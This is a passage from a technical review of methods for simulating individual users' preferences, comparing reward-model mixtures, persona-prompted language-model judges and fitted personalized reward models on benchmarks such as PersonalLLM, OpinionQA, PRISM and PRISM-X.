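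Dong and colleagues found that the same rule would discard 84 percent of the pairs in their eight-model version of PersonalLLM. The rule also increases disagreement among the simulated users, who mostly agree before filtering. With ten models, the remaining examples have splits of seven to three, six to four or five to five, so two randomly chosen models disagree on at least 47 percent of them.

The experiment tested how well a personalized reward model adapts to a new user. Barreto and colleagues left out one reward model at a time, trained their model on the others' choices, then used 50 choices from the one left out to learn its preferences. In most cases, their method matched or significantly beat both a standard reward model and a simpler method of adapting one. They conjecture that its advantage would be greater with the real people whose choices trained the reward models, because averaging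 probably smoothed out some of those people's differences.

The conjecture is plausible, but it concerns only one of the ways people differ from reward models. Real people would have more varied tastes, but they would also make more random errors, which would make 50 choices a less reliable guide to a person's preferences. Experiments with reward models can't show which effect is larger.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

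Reward models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to taste. If two models have learned the same preferences but each misjudges a random 20 percent of close calls, they will disagree on 32 percent of those calls, more than the TL;DR workers did on their own close calls. PersonalLLM's eight strong responses produce many close calls, and some of its ten reward models judge ordinary chat poorly.

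Zollo and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the disagreement is meaningful. Votes varied more on prompts that contain words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that begin with "who", "when" or "where". We would expect people to differ more on the first group too.

This result fits the taste explanation but doesn't rule out error, since either would make votes on poems more varied. Reward models have much less basis for agreement on a poem than on a question about a date, which often has one correct answer, so a weak model's ranking of eight poems may be close to arbitrary.

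To help separate differences in taste from error, an experimenter could train the same reward model several times on the same human choices, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Any disagreement between the copies would be error, because they all learned from the same people. If the copies disagreed nearly as often as PersonalLLM's ten models do, there would be little reason to interpret the benchmark's variation as differences in taste.

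Mixtures can therefore both understate and overstate human disagreement. They may miss people who want a spiritual reply, because the majority outvoted them in every training set, and may include a simulated user who differs from the others only in reacting mistakenly to alarming words. Adjusting α would not fix this, because it increases or decreases both kinds of difference together.

### Would base models make more varied users?

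Judges prompted with written profiles give similar judgments for a different reason. They are usually chat models, which have gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes them helpful and consistent assistants. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that this training makes chat models bad at imitating people, and propose using base models, which lack it.

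Their argument starts from what a base model learns. Its training text comes from a huge number of authors, with different personalities, moods and goals. Given a conversation c, the probability that the next utterance is u is an average over the possible speakers z:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

where p(z | c) is the probability that the speaker is of type z. A good base model approximates this whole mixture. If the conversation gives few clues about the speaker, many types remain possible and the model's continuations vary widely. A life story narrows the possibilities to people who might have written it. According to Kang and colleagues, instruction tuning largely replaces this range of speakers with one assistant's voice, and a profile doesn't fully bring the range back.

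One study compared seven base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Each model wrote eight possible next messages for a human speaker in conversations from five English-language collections. On three of the collections, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two bodies of text match, where 1 means they are statistically indistinguishable. The instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. In a separate test on Reddit conversations, the instruction-tuned versions' eight messages were also more alike in wording and meaning than the base models' messages.

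An instruction-tuned model can overplay a profile. In one test, the simulated user had a private list of travel preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The human participant and the base model both replied that they were doing fine, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, the instruction-tuned models' messages contained 2.8 to 6.6 recognizable preferences each, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Some of this gap arose because the tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to detect.

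Base models sometimes write something that doesn't belong in the conversation, and they can stray from what the person wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a "tandem" model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one without editing it. They compared how often people and models made particular sequences of three conversational moves, such as requesting and informing. The tandem model's distance from the human pattern was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger base models were at about 0.33 and their tuned versions at 0.32 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from combining the two kinds of model.

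These tests measure how varied simulated users' writing is, as does PRISM-X's comparison, which found that simulated conversations covered a narrower range than real ones. They don't measure how much simulated users differ when choosing between two responses. A model that always writes in the same voice could still choose differently for a devout user and a secular one. But an assistant's own standard for a good answer could also push all its simulated users towards the same choice, just as Kang and colleagues found a narrowing in writing. The results are a reason to test for this effect, but they don't show that it occurs.

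More variety in a base model's answers would not necessarily mean greater differences between users. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit many people, so two runs with the same short profile can produce two different people. They recommend adding each newly revealed trait to the profile before the next question, or starting with a long life story, which fits fewer people.

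For preference pairs, an experimenter could give a base model a life story written for one person and record the probability it assigns to each choice. Repeating this with the choices in both orders, and with several life stories for the same person, would show how much of the variation comes from the person and how much from the wording.

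## How closely does each kind of user match real people?

A simulated population can match the spread of opinion among real people without predicting any one person's choices. Zollo and colleagues compared their reward-model mixtures with people only on this spread, using survey questions on which random answers also score well. Written profiles allow a stricter test because a profile can describe a real person, whose choices can then be compared with the simulated user's. Kirk and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o in the PRISM-X experiment.

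### The survey test for mixtures

The questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Thousands of Americans answered each poll, and the dataset sorts them into 60 overlapping groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and people aged 65 or over.

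For each question, Santurkar and colleagues compare the share of people choosing each option with the share in a simulated population. They number the options in order and measure the Wasserstein distance in steps from one option to the next. With N options it can't exceed N − 1 steps, so the score for one question is

score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

The overall score is the average across questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

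Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The table gives the scores of four invented populations.

| Simulated population | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0.95 |
| Leans too far towards "not at all" | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.83 |
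| Answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Always gives the commonest human answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

In the second row, 10 percent of the answers have to move two steps and another 10 percent have to move three, an average of 0.5 steps across all answers. Dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.83.

Zollo and colleagues put OpinionQA's questions to their simulated users, each a mixture of reward models, presumably by treating each option as a response and letting each user pick the one with the highest score. Compared with the US population as a whole, the users scored 0.839, higher than any of the nine language models that Santurkar and colleagues had tested. They also scored at least as high as those models for 59 of the 60 groups. The exception was people who hadn't finished high school, for whom OpenAI's model ada scored 0.835 and the users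 0.832. For very conservative people, ada and the users tied at 0.811.

Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, is a surprising runner-up, coming within 0.016 of the mixtures on average across the 60 groups. It has 350 million parameters and was trained only to predict text. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a far larger model trained on human feedback, scores only 0.66 to 0.72.

### What random answers would score

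The last row of the table shows how a stronger model can score so much lower. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically puts more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. Even if such a model picks the most common answer to every question, it can score below a model that answers at random, because people's answers are much more spread out than its own.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, measured how well random answers do, using about 500 of OpinionQA's questions and 22 of its groups. Giving every option the same probability produced an average distance of 0.178 from the human answers. This is a score of about 0.82 if they scale distances as Santurkar and colleagues do, which the size of their figures suggests. On that scale, a fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.97, and language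 models that Suh and colleagues trained on other survey results scored 0.89 to 0.91.

The two tests use different questions and groups, so we can't conclude that the mixtures beat random answers by exactly 0.02. But 0.839 is much closer to the score for random answers than to the score for real people. It is also lower than the score of any group of Americans, since Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups, taken alone, resembles the whole population more closely than any of their models does, and Zollo and colleagues describe their users as only nearly as representative as some large groups.

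If each of the ten reward models picked one of the four options in the example at random, a mixture population with a low α would get a similar score, 0.82 on average. Disagreement caused by errors would therefore look almost as representative as disagreement caused by differences in taste.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, suspected that scores of this kind depend mostly on how evenly people's answers are spread. They gave 43 language models questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the untuned models' answers were close to random. All the models then appeared to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The same pattern held on the Pew polls behind OpinionQA.

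In those polls, people with low incomes and political moderates give the most evenly spread answers within their categories, while people 65 and over and widowed people give the least evenly spread. PersonalLLM's scores follow this pattern closely, which could happen even if its simulated users shared nobody's opinions. Among income groups it matches the poorest best (0.838), and among political groups it matches moderates best (0.838). Among age groups it matches people 65 and over worst (0.818), and among marital-status groups it matches widowed people worst (0.819).

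The results also show some signs of real opinion. The mixtures' lead over ada ranges from zero for very conservative people and 0.007 for Republicans to 0.030 for Democrats and 0.038 for atheists. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Reward models also learn from human feedback, so they may lean the same way. If so, the mixtures are better than random at matching some Americans but hardly better for others.

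### One population for sixty groups

Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with every group, so beating the older models for 59 groups does not amount to 59 separate successes. None of the simulated users is a Muslim, a widow or a Republican. The groups also overlap, because each respondent counts once under each of 12 traits, such as age, income and religion. A simulated population that matches the whole country well will usually match most of its groups well too.

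A single population also can't match two groups that disagree. If Democrats and Republicans give opposite answers to a question, moving closer to one group means moving away from the other. The test therefore doesn't show that an experimenter could use a mixture to represent Muslims in particular, which would require weights that match Muslims' answers better than they match everyone else's.

Profiles at least let the experimenter name the group, but the results on this kind of question are not much better. Suh and colleagues described each of the 22 groups to Llama 3 70B in three ways. Stating the person's group as the answer to an earlier question scored about 0.86, as did a short first-person biography. Telling the model to answer as if it belonged to the group scored only 0.79, which is worse than random answers.

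Answering survey questions is also very different from the task that simulated users are meant to perform. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether a model's multiple-choice opinions carry over to open-ended text. Reward models have a further problem. They are trained to score whole replies to requests, so a bare answer such as "Not much" looks like a poor chatbot reply, whatever opinion it expresses. Even a simulated population that perfectly matched Americans' views on religion might not match the share who want a spiritual reply when grieving.

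A more relevant test could use the Community Alignment dataset. A mixture population would judge the same sets of chatbot responses that people judged, and the experimenter would compare how the votes split in each group. The comparison should include random votes as a baseline.

### No person to compare a mixture with

Nobody can test whether PersonalLLM's simulated users accurately predict individual choices, because their weights are random and don't represent any particular person. To test this, researchers would first have to fit a weight vector to a real person's choices.

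With most invented profiles, there is no real person to ask which reply they prefer. The 73-year-old gardener in PERSONA, for example, doesn't exist, so Castricato and colleagues asked people to imagine being her or one of the other people in their profiles.

### People imitating a profile

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 participants and assigned four to each of 20 profiles. Each participant answered ten questions as the person in their profile would. For each question, the researchers took the majority answer of three participants, keeping the fourth as a spare, and compared it with the answers of language models given the same profile.

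GPT-4's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. With ten questions and chance agreement at 50 percent, a kappa in this range means GPT-4 matched people on eight or nine of the ten. Castricato and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can express a profile's preferences much as people do, and report higher agreement for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

However, the participants were not the people described in the profiles. Suppose a 25-year-old participant reads about a retired Filipino-American manager and guesses that she would like a reply that mentions family. If GPT-4 makes the same guess, both may be relying on the same stereotype, and a real woman of that description might find the reply patronizing. High agreement shows that GPT-4's guesses from a profile are similar to those of human readers. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated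 feedback may not mimic real preferences perfectly.

The questions may also have been easy. The researchers created them by rewriting answers to suit each profile, so participants probably chose between an original answer and a tailored one. Anyone who noticed which answer was tailored could give the expected response without understanding the person in detail. Taking the majority vote of three people would then remove most of the remaining disagreement.

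Castricato and colleagues also report that the language models agree with one another when they play the same profile. This is weak evidence of realism, because models can share a mistake. In *Re-Centering Humans*, Zhang and colleagues asked people and five language models which facts about a user should affect a reply. The models' average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 with one another but only 0.30 with people, who averaged 0.43 among themselves. Each person marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 percent. A judge that treats too many facts as relevant might let Ana's faith influence its choice between two soup recipes.

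### Simulating the participants of PRISM-X

PRISM-X allowed a direct comparison because the people in the profiles took part in the experiment. Kirk and colleagues already had the demographics, self-described values and instructions for an AI that the 530 returning participants had supplied for PRISM. This information was two years old, but 92 percent of participants agreed that their instructions still reflected what they wanted, so outdated profiles are unlikely to explain much of the results below.

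In each trial, a participant talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The first was an unmodified Llama model. The second had extra training on the combined choices of all PRISM participants. The third had similar training but also learned a separate representation of each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants did up to four trials: one on any topic they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing.

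Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant in two versions of the experiment. In the easier version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the harder one, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the four chatbots and then ranked them. After excluding trials with technical errors, the researchers compared 1,855 rankings by 497 participants with GPT-4o's.

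### The average ranking

Kirk and colleagues summarized the real and simulated rankings separately by estimating a "worth" for each chatbot, which determines how likely it is to come first. The two sets of worths correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each one compares only four pairs of numbers. People clearly preferred the two chatbots with extra training to the other two, and a simulator that reproduced this preference would get a high correlation whatever else it got wrong. In the version with a correlation of 0.99, GPT-4o put the top two chatbots in the wrong order, ranking the one trained on everyone's choices above the one trained for the individual. Researchers working on personalization would particularly want to know which of those two is better.

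A program that preferred longer replies would have matched the human ranking nearly as well, without using any profiles. The first replies averaged 262 characters for the chatbot with a description in its prompt, 306 for the unmodified model, and 355 for the two with extra training. Across the four chatbots, these lengths correlate at 0.97 with how often participants chose each one's first reply as the best.

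### Individual rankings

To compare one participant's ranking with its simulated counterpart, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ. Four chatbots form six pairs, and two rankings either agree or disagree about which member of each pair is better. The formula is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / 6

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. If Ana ranks the chatbots A, B, C, D and her simulated counterpart ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

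People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers also needed a realistic upper limit on how closely a simulated user could match them. Participants had ranked the chatbots and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first.

| Ranking compared with the participant's | Average τ | Pairs ranked the same way | Same favourite |
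|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

GPT-4o's success at naming the favourite was about a third of the way from chance to the human ceiling in the easier version, and about a sixth of the way in the harder one.

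The profiles may contribute little even to these modest gains. In 32 percent of trials, participants chose the individually trained chatbot's first reply as the best. A program that always picked that chatbot would have predicted these opening choices about as often as GPT-4o predicted participants' final favourites after its own conversations. GPT-4o also shared people's general preferences for longer, more specific and more flattering replies. In the easier version, those preferences alone could raise its accuracy above chance. Repeating the simulation with the profiles swapped between participants would show how much the right profile helps.

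The human ceiling isn't exact either. Participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session, so they could remember one while giving the other. They might have agreed with themselves less if the two had been a month apart. The ceiling is also too high for the harder version, where GPT-4o and the participant judged different conversations. A chatbot might give the participant excellent advice about stress but give GPT-4o a dull answer about something else, so even a perfect copy of the participant could rank the chatbots differently.

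The gap is harder to excuse in the easier version, where GPT-4o judged the same text as the participant but still ranked about four in ten pairs in the opposite order.

### How errors cancel out

The order of the conversations is part of the explanation. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the four chatbots in every trial, so each position should have held the favourite 25 percent of the time. For people, each position held the favourite 23 to 29 percent of the time. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the first one best in 34 percent of trials and the last one best in 15 percent. After its own conversations, it ranked the first best in 45 percent and the last best in 7 percent.

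A bias like this makes many individual predictions wrong but barely affects the average ranking. The order was shuffled, so each chatbot came first about equally often and gained about as many wins from the bias as it lost. Over 1,855 trials, these errors mostly cancelled out and left the preferences that GPT-4o shared with people in general. If the chatbots had always appeared in the same order, the one shown first could have won because of its position.

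Averaging rankings over several orders would make the individual predictions less noisy but could not supply knowledge of the participant that GPT-4o lacked.

### Simulated conversations

When GPT-4o chose the topic, it tended towards general policy questions, such as remote work, universal basic income and work–life balance. Topics that came up only in the human conversations included abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and events after GPT-4o's training. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training data and its safety training, which makes it avoid raising sensitive subjects.

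The simulated participants also resembled one another more than real people did. The researchers turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart different users' messages were. They compared these distances for real and simulated users. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded 0.90 for every type of conversation, so the two sets of distances hardly overlapped. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied the most.

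Another model, GPT-5.4, scored users' writing on scales from 1 to 10. Real people, whose messages had typos and abrupt fragments, averaged 7.3 for naturalness, while simulated users averaged 2.3. The simulated users scored higher for flattering the chatbot (3.4 against 1.2) and for repeating details from their profiles (3.6 against 1.4). For example, a real devout person might just ask how to get through a funeral, while a simulated one might first state her religion, age and values.

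These differences made the chatbots' replies more flattering, more specific and more opinionated in the simulated conversations. When a real person became more flattering, the chatbot's next reply tended to become more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, it tended to become less flattering. A simulated user who holds whole conversations therefore judges different text from what a real person would see. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having simulated users judge a fixed set of responses.

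Kirk and colleagues caution that the simulator they tested, GPT-4o with a profile in its prompt, is a widely used but simple kind. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now far behind the best models. The researchers expect newer methods that train a simulator on real people's behaviour to do better. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting the simple method for individual predictions, but it doesn't show how well a better simulator could do.

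### Rating personalized replies

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a related task. They took facts about real chatbot users from their past conversations and had five language models write both a generic reply to a prompt and one that used the relevant facts. Three people then rated which reply they preferred in light of each fact, from 1 (generic) to 5 (personalized). The same five models also judged the replies.

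| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The correlations compare the order of the ratings, so a judge's ratings can be too high overall and still correlate well with people's. Llama's ratings were the most inflated and had the highest correlation. People rated the personalized reply as no better than the generic one in 55 percent of cases, and every model rated personalization more favourably than they did.

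Zhang and colleagues also trained three small reward models on the human ratings, which reached a correlation of only about 0.3. Limited training data may partly explain this, since the study had only 367 averaged ratings in total. Unlike these models, PersonalLLM's reward models never saw facts about a user, so the result is weak evidence about mixtures. But it shows that replacing a language-model judge with a trained reward model doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to people's.

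A correlation of 0.3 is low partly because the three raters disagreed among themselves. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.325. By a standard formula, a similar fourth rater's scores would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three, and those of a judge who knew the raters' shared opinion exactly would correlate at about 0.77. The best language models therefore come fairly close to a fourth human rater but fall well short of measuring the raters' shared opinion reliably.

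The models' ratings were generous partly because several of the open models favored replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The human raters showed almost no preference either way. The models that wrote such phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges. If a researcher used one of these models to simulate Ana, a chatbot could get higher ratings by mentioning her faith in every reply.

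As in PERSONA's check, the raters judged on behalf of someone else. They read facts about a stranger and imagined which reply would suit that person, who might have disagreed with all three raters. Zhang and colleagues say that, ideally, the user for whom a reply is personalized should judge it.

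## Can either kind of user be fitted to a real person's choices?

Researchers can fit both kinds of simulated user to a real person's recorded choices, but so far this has only slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices. PersonalLLM starts with random weights and PERSONA with invented profiles. If Ana has judged 20 preference pairs, an experimenter can look for the weights that best explain her choices, or have a language model write a profile of her from those choices. The experimenter can then test how well each simulated user predicts choices of Ana's that weren't used in the fitting.

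A user fitted in this way is also a personalized reward model, and most of the researchers below set out to build one. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies are for choices between two responses, where guessing would give 50 percent.

### Fitting the weights

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, fit weights with a method called Meta Reward Modeling. A user's score for response y to prompt x has the same form as in PersonalLLM:

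r(x, y) = Σ w_k · φ_k(x, y)

Here φ_k is the k-th base reward function and w_k is the user's weight on it. Cai and colleagues use only two base functions and find that adding more makes little difference. They learn these functions from many users' choices, whereas PersonalLLM uses ten reward models that are already trained. The functions take as input the internal representations of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward.

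Everyone starts with the same weights, w_0. The method then takes one step in the direction that makes the user's recorded choices more probable:

w_u = w_0 − η ∇L_u(w_0)

L_u is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of each choice, added up over the user's choices, and η sets the size of the step. Written out for one weight, the step is

w_u,k = w_0,k + η Σ (1 − P) · (φ_k(x, chosen) − φ_k(x, rejected))

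where P is the probability that the starting weights gave to the user's actual choice. A choice therefore raises the weight of any function that scored the chosen response higher, and an unexpected choice raises it more.

Suppose function A scores the spiritual reply 1 and the secular reply 0, function B does the reverse, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The two replies then have equal scores, so P is 0.5. If Ana picks the spiritual reply and η is 0.2, her weight on A rises to 0.6 and her weight on B falls to 0.4.

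Weights fitted to a handful of choices can easily be wrong, so the starting weights, w_0, matter. For each training user, Cai and colleagues take a step from w_0 using 10 percent of the user's choices and check the resulting weights on the other 90 percent. They then adjust w_0 and the base functions to improve the results, counting users more heavily if the method predicts their choices badly.

The researchers tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, who had about six conversations each, and on 40 Reddit TL;DR workers. On PRISM, it predicted 65.3 percent of choices, compared with 64.4 percent for a standard reward model trained on everyone's choices. On TL;DR, it predicted 69.6 to 69.7 percent, compared with 67.8 to 68.1 percent for the standard model.

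Not all of these small gains come from personalization. The standard model appears to use representations from the first version of Skywork-Reward, while the best results for Meta Reward Modeling use the second. With the first version, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9 percent on PRISM, a lead of half a point, and led by about one point on TL;DR.

When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights separately, without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1 percent, below that of the standard model, which ignores who the user is. LoRe also did worse than the standard model on PRISM. With so few choices per person, fitting noise can lower accuracy more than learning the person's taste raises it.

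Using the first version of Skywork-Reward, the method predicted only 38 percent of choices for the worst tenth of PRISM users. Selecting the worst tenth by their test results guarantees a low figure when each person has few test pairs. If the method's true accuracy were 65 percent for every user and each had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 37 percent by chance.

*FaST* (2025) is a closer match to PersonalLLM because it keeps its reward models fixed and learns only a person's weights on them. Each reward model measures a single feature of a response, which makes the weights easier to interpret than weights on general reward models. None of these studies fits a mixture of PersonalLLM's ten reward models to a real person's choices, so it is unknown whether any such mixture resembles Ana.

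### Writing a profile from past choices

Ana's choice of the spiritual reply could reflect her faith or a taste for warm language. A profile writer has to decide between such explanations with very little evidence. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing explanations on other choices by the same person.

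The SynthesizeMe method first shows a language model some of the user's preference pairs and asks it to guess each choice and explain the guess. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. After ten attempts with different random subsets, it keeps the set of explanations that best helps predict choices set aside for validation. The language model turns these explanations into a profile, which the method uses to select a few informative examples of the user's past choices. The judge sees both the profile and the examples.

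Ryan and colleagues tested the method on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The table gives the results with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with the written profile | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
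| Judge with profile and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Standard reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Reward model with the written profile | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The margins of error for the judges are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 on PRISM. With this model, all of the judge's improvement came from the examples, not the profile. Profiles helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more, raising its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7 to 57.4 percent, or to 59.2 percent when it followed profile-writing instructions developed with the 70B model. The method also improved accuracy on PRISM for each of seven other models, by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

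The profiles contain some information about their subjects. PRISM's participants had stated what they wanted from an AI model, so Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether profiles strongly matched these statements. For profiles written by the 70B model, it found a strong match in 56 percent of cases when the profile was paired with its own subject's statement and in 46 to 47 percent when the pairing was random, so most of what matched would also have fitted another person.

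The standard reward model in the table beat every judge, even though it uses no information about the individual. It was trained on thousands of choices to predict what users of each platform tend to like. The selection of test pairs probably exaggerates its lead, though. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, which removes the easy cases that judges get right.

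### Showing the judge past decisions

If examples matter more than profiles, a judge might do better with examples that include the person's reasons. *PERSONAJUDGE* tests this with 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or say they were neutral. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The judge first predicts whether an annotator has a preference and then, if so, which response they prefer.

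In the best consistent set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw eight of the annotator's past decisions with their spoken reasons. Its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.1 percent on judgements of harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness. Guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. Records of what annotators had clicked on and read were easier to collect but usually made the predictions worse.

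These gains are for the best of many set-ups. Averaged over all models and kinds of example, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. On average, the method did not significantly beat a program that always gives each annotator's most common answer. Knowledge of the individual should help most when an annotator disagrees with the majority, but the judge was right in 36 to 37 percent of those cases, barely better than a random guess.

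A judge can also benefit from examples without learning which responses the person preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained to read a user's past choices in the prompt. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels to describe a user with the opposite taste, but 86 percent of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same.

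The models did use the examples, because accuracy on the training data was much higher with the examples than without. The researchers suspect that the models relied on other clues, such as the user's earlier questions. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they tested trained reward models, so the result may not carry over to chat models that judge from a prompt. Swapping the labels would be an easy way to check those models too.

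### Comparing the two on PRISM

Training can make a profile-based judge much more accurate. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer a profile from past choices, write scoring criteria for the current prompt, and score the responses. Ana's criteria could therefore mention faith when she is grieving and leave it out when she wants a recipe. The training rewards both correct predictions and criteria that reflect what users say they want.

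Four studies have tested some of these methods on PRISM. The table leaves out versions of P-GenRM that combine several sets of criteria. Ryan and colleagues' figures here are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Ryan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge not fitted to choices | 52.8% | 52.0% | – | 62.4% |
| SynthesizeMe's judge | 55.2% | 54.7% | 63.7% | 63.2% |
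| P-GenRM | – | 65.3% | – | 66.2% |
| Skywork-Reward V2, not trained on PRISM | – | – | 60.3% | 64.7% |
| Standard reward model trained on PRISM | 64.3% | 63.3% | 64.4% | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | – | 65.3% | 69.1% |

The last column comes from *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a simulator trained on prediction markets and compares it with many others.

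Only figures in the same column are comparable. Skywork-Reward V2's accuracy differs by more than four points between the two studies that tested it. Zhao and colleagues count only pairs whose ratings differ by more than 5 points out of 100, which removes many near-ties. They also pool all the pairs, while Cai and colleagues average over users.

SynthesizeMe's judge scores about 55 percent in the first two columns and 63 to 64 percent in the others, probably mainly because the first two studies use the pairs on which judges disagreed. OpenAI's o3, given no information about the user, showed a similar gap, scoring 56.3 percent on those pairs and 62.4 percent on a sample that Zhang and colleagues drew from PRISM, apparently without filtering for disagreement.

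Base models matter too. On the filtered pairs, P-GenRM beat SynthesizeMe's judge by more than ten points, but P-GenRM had been trained on this kind of data and the judge had only a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 their prompt for inferring a profile and criteria, it scored 63.9 percent without further training, compared with 58.5 percent with SynthesizeMe. Their prompt can include what users say they want as well as what they chose, so some of that lead may come from the extra information.

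P-GenRM's accuracy rose to 68.1 percent when it combined 16 of its own sets of criteria with those of eight similar users. Using only the similar users' criteria gave 57.7 percent, which suggests that the person's own history mattered.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Meta Reward Modeling, the fitted mixture, beat SynthesizeMe's judge by about six points. But Meta Reward Modeling had trained on PRISM, used an 8B reward model and adapted to each user's other conversations, while SynthesizeMe used a general-purpose 4B model with no such training. Any overlap between training and test conversations would also favour the trained models. Zhao and colleagues say they include the results of models trained on each benchmark for reference, not as a like-for-like comparison.

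Much of the mixture's lead probably comes from learning what PRISM's participants like in general. In Cai and colleagues' study, Meta Reward Modeling beat the untrained Skywork model by 5.0 points, and the standard reward model, which ignores who the user is, beat it by 4.1. Zhao and colleagues also tested WIMHF-RM, a 4B reward model trained on PRISM. It scored 69.5 percent, slightly more than Meta Reward Modeling. They list it among personalized models but describe no step that fits it to individuals.

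The gap was smaller on the Community Alignment dataset, where the task is to pick a person's favourite from up to four responses. Meta Reward Modeling was right 44.2 percent of the time, P-GenRM 44.0 percent and SynthesizeMe 40.4 percent. A 4B judge given relevant examples from the user's history reached 42.9 percent without training.

### Does the fit capture the person?

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) seems to show profile-prompted judges failing completely. A language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. Each method was fitted to preference pairs from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions, then picked one of the 64. SynthesizeMe's judge achieved only 1 to 2 percent of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a judge with no profile did about as well. LoRe and several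 other methods that fit numbers to each user did much better.

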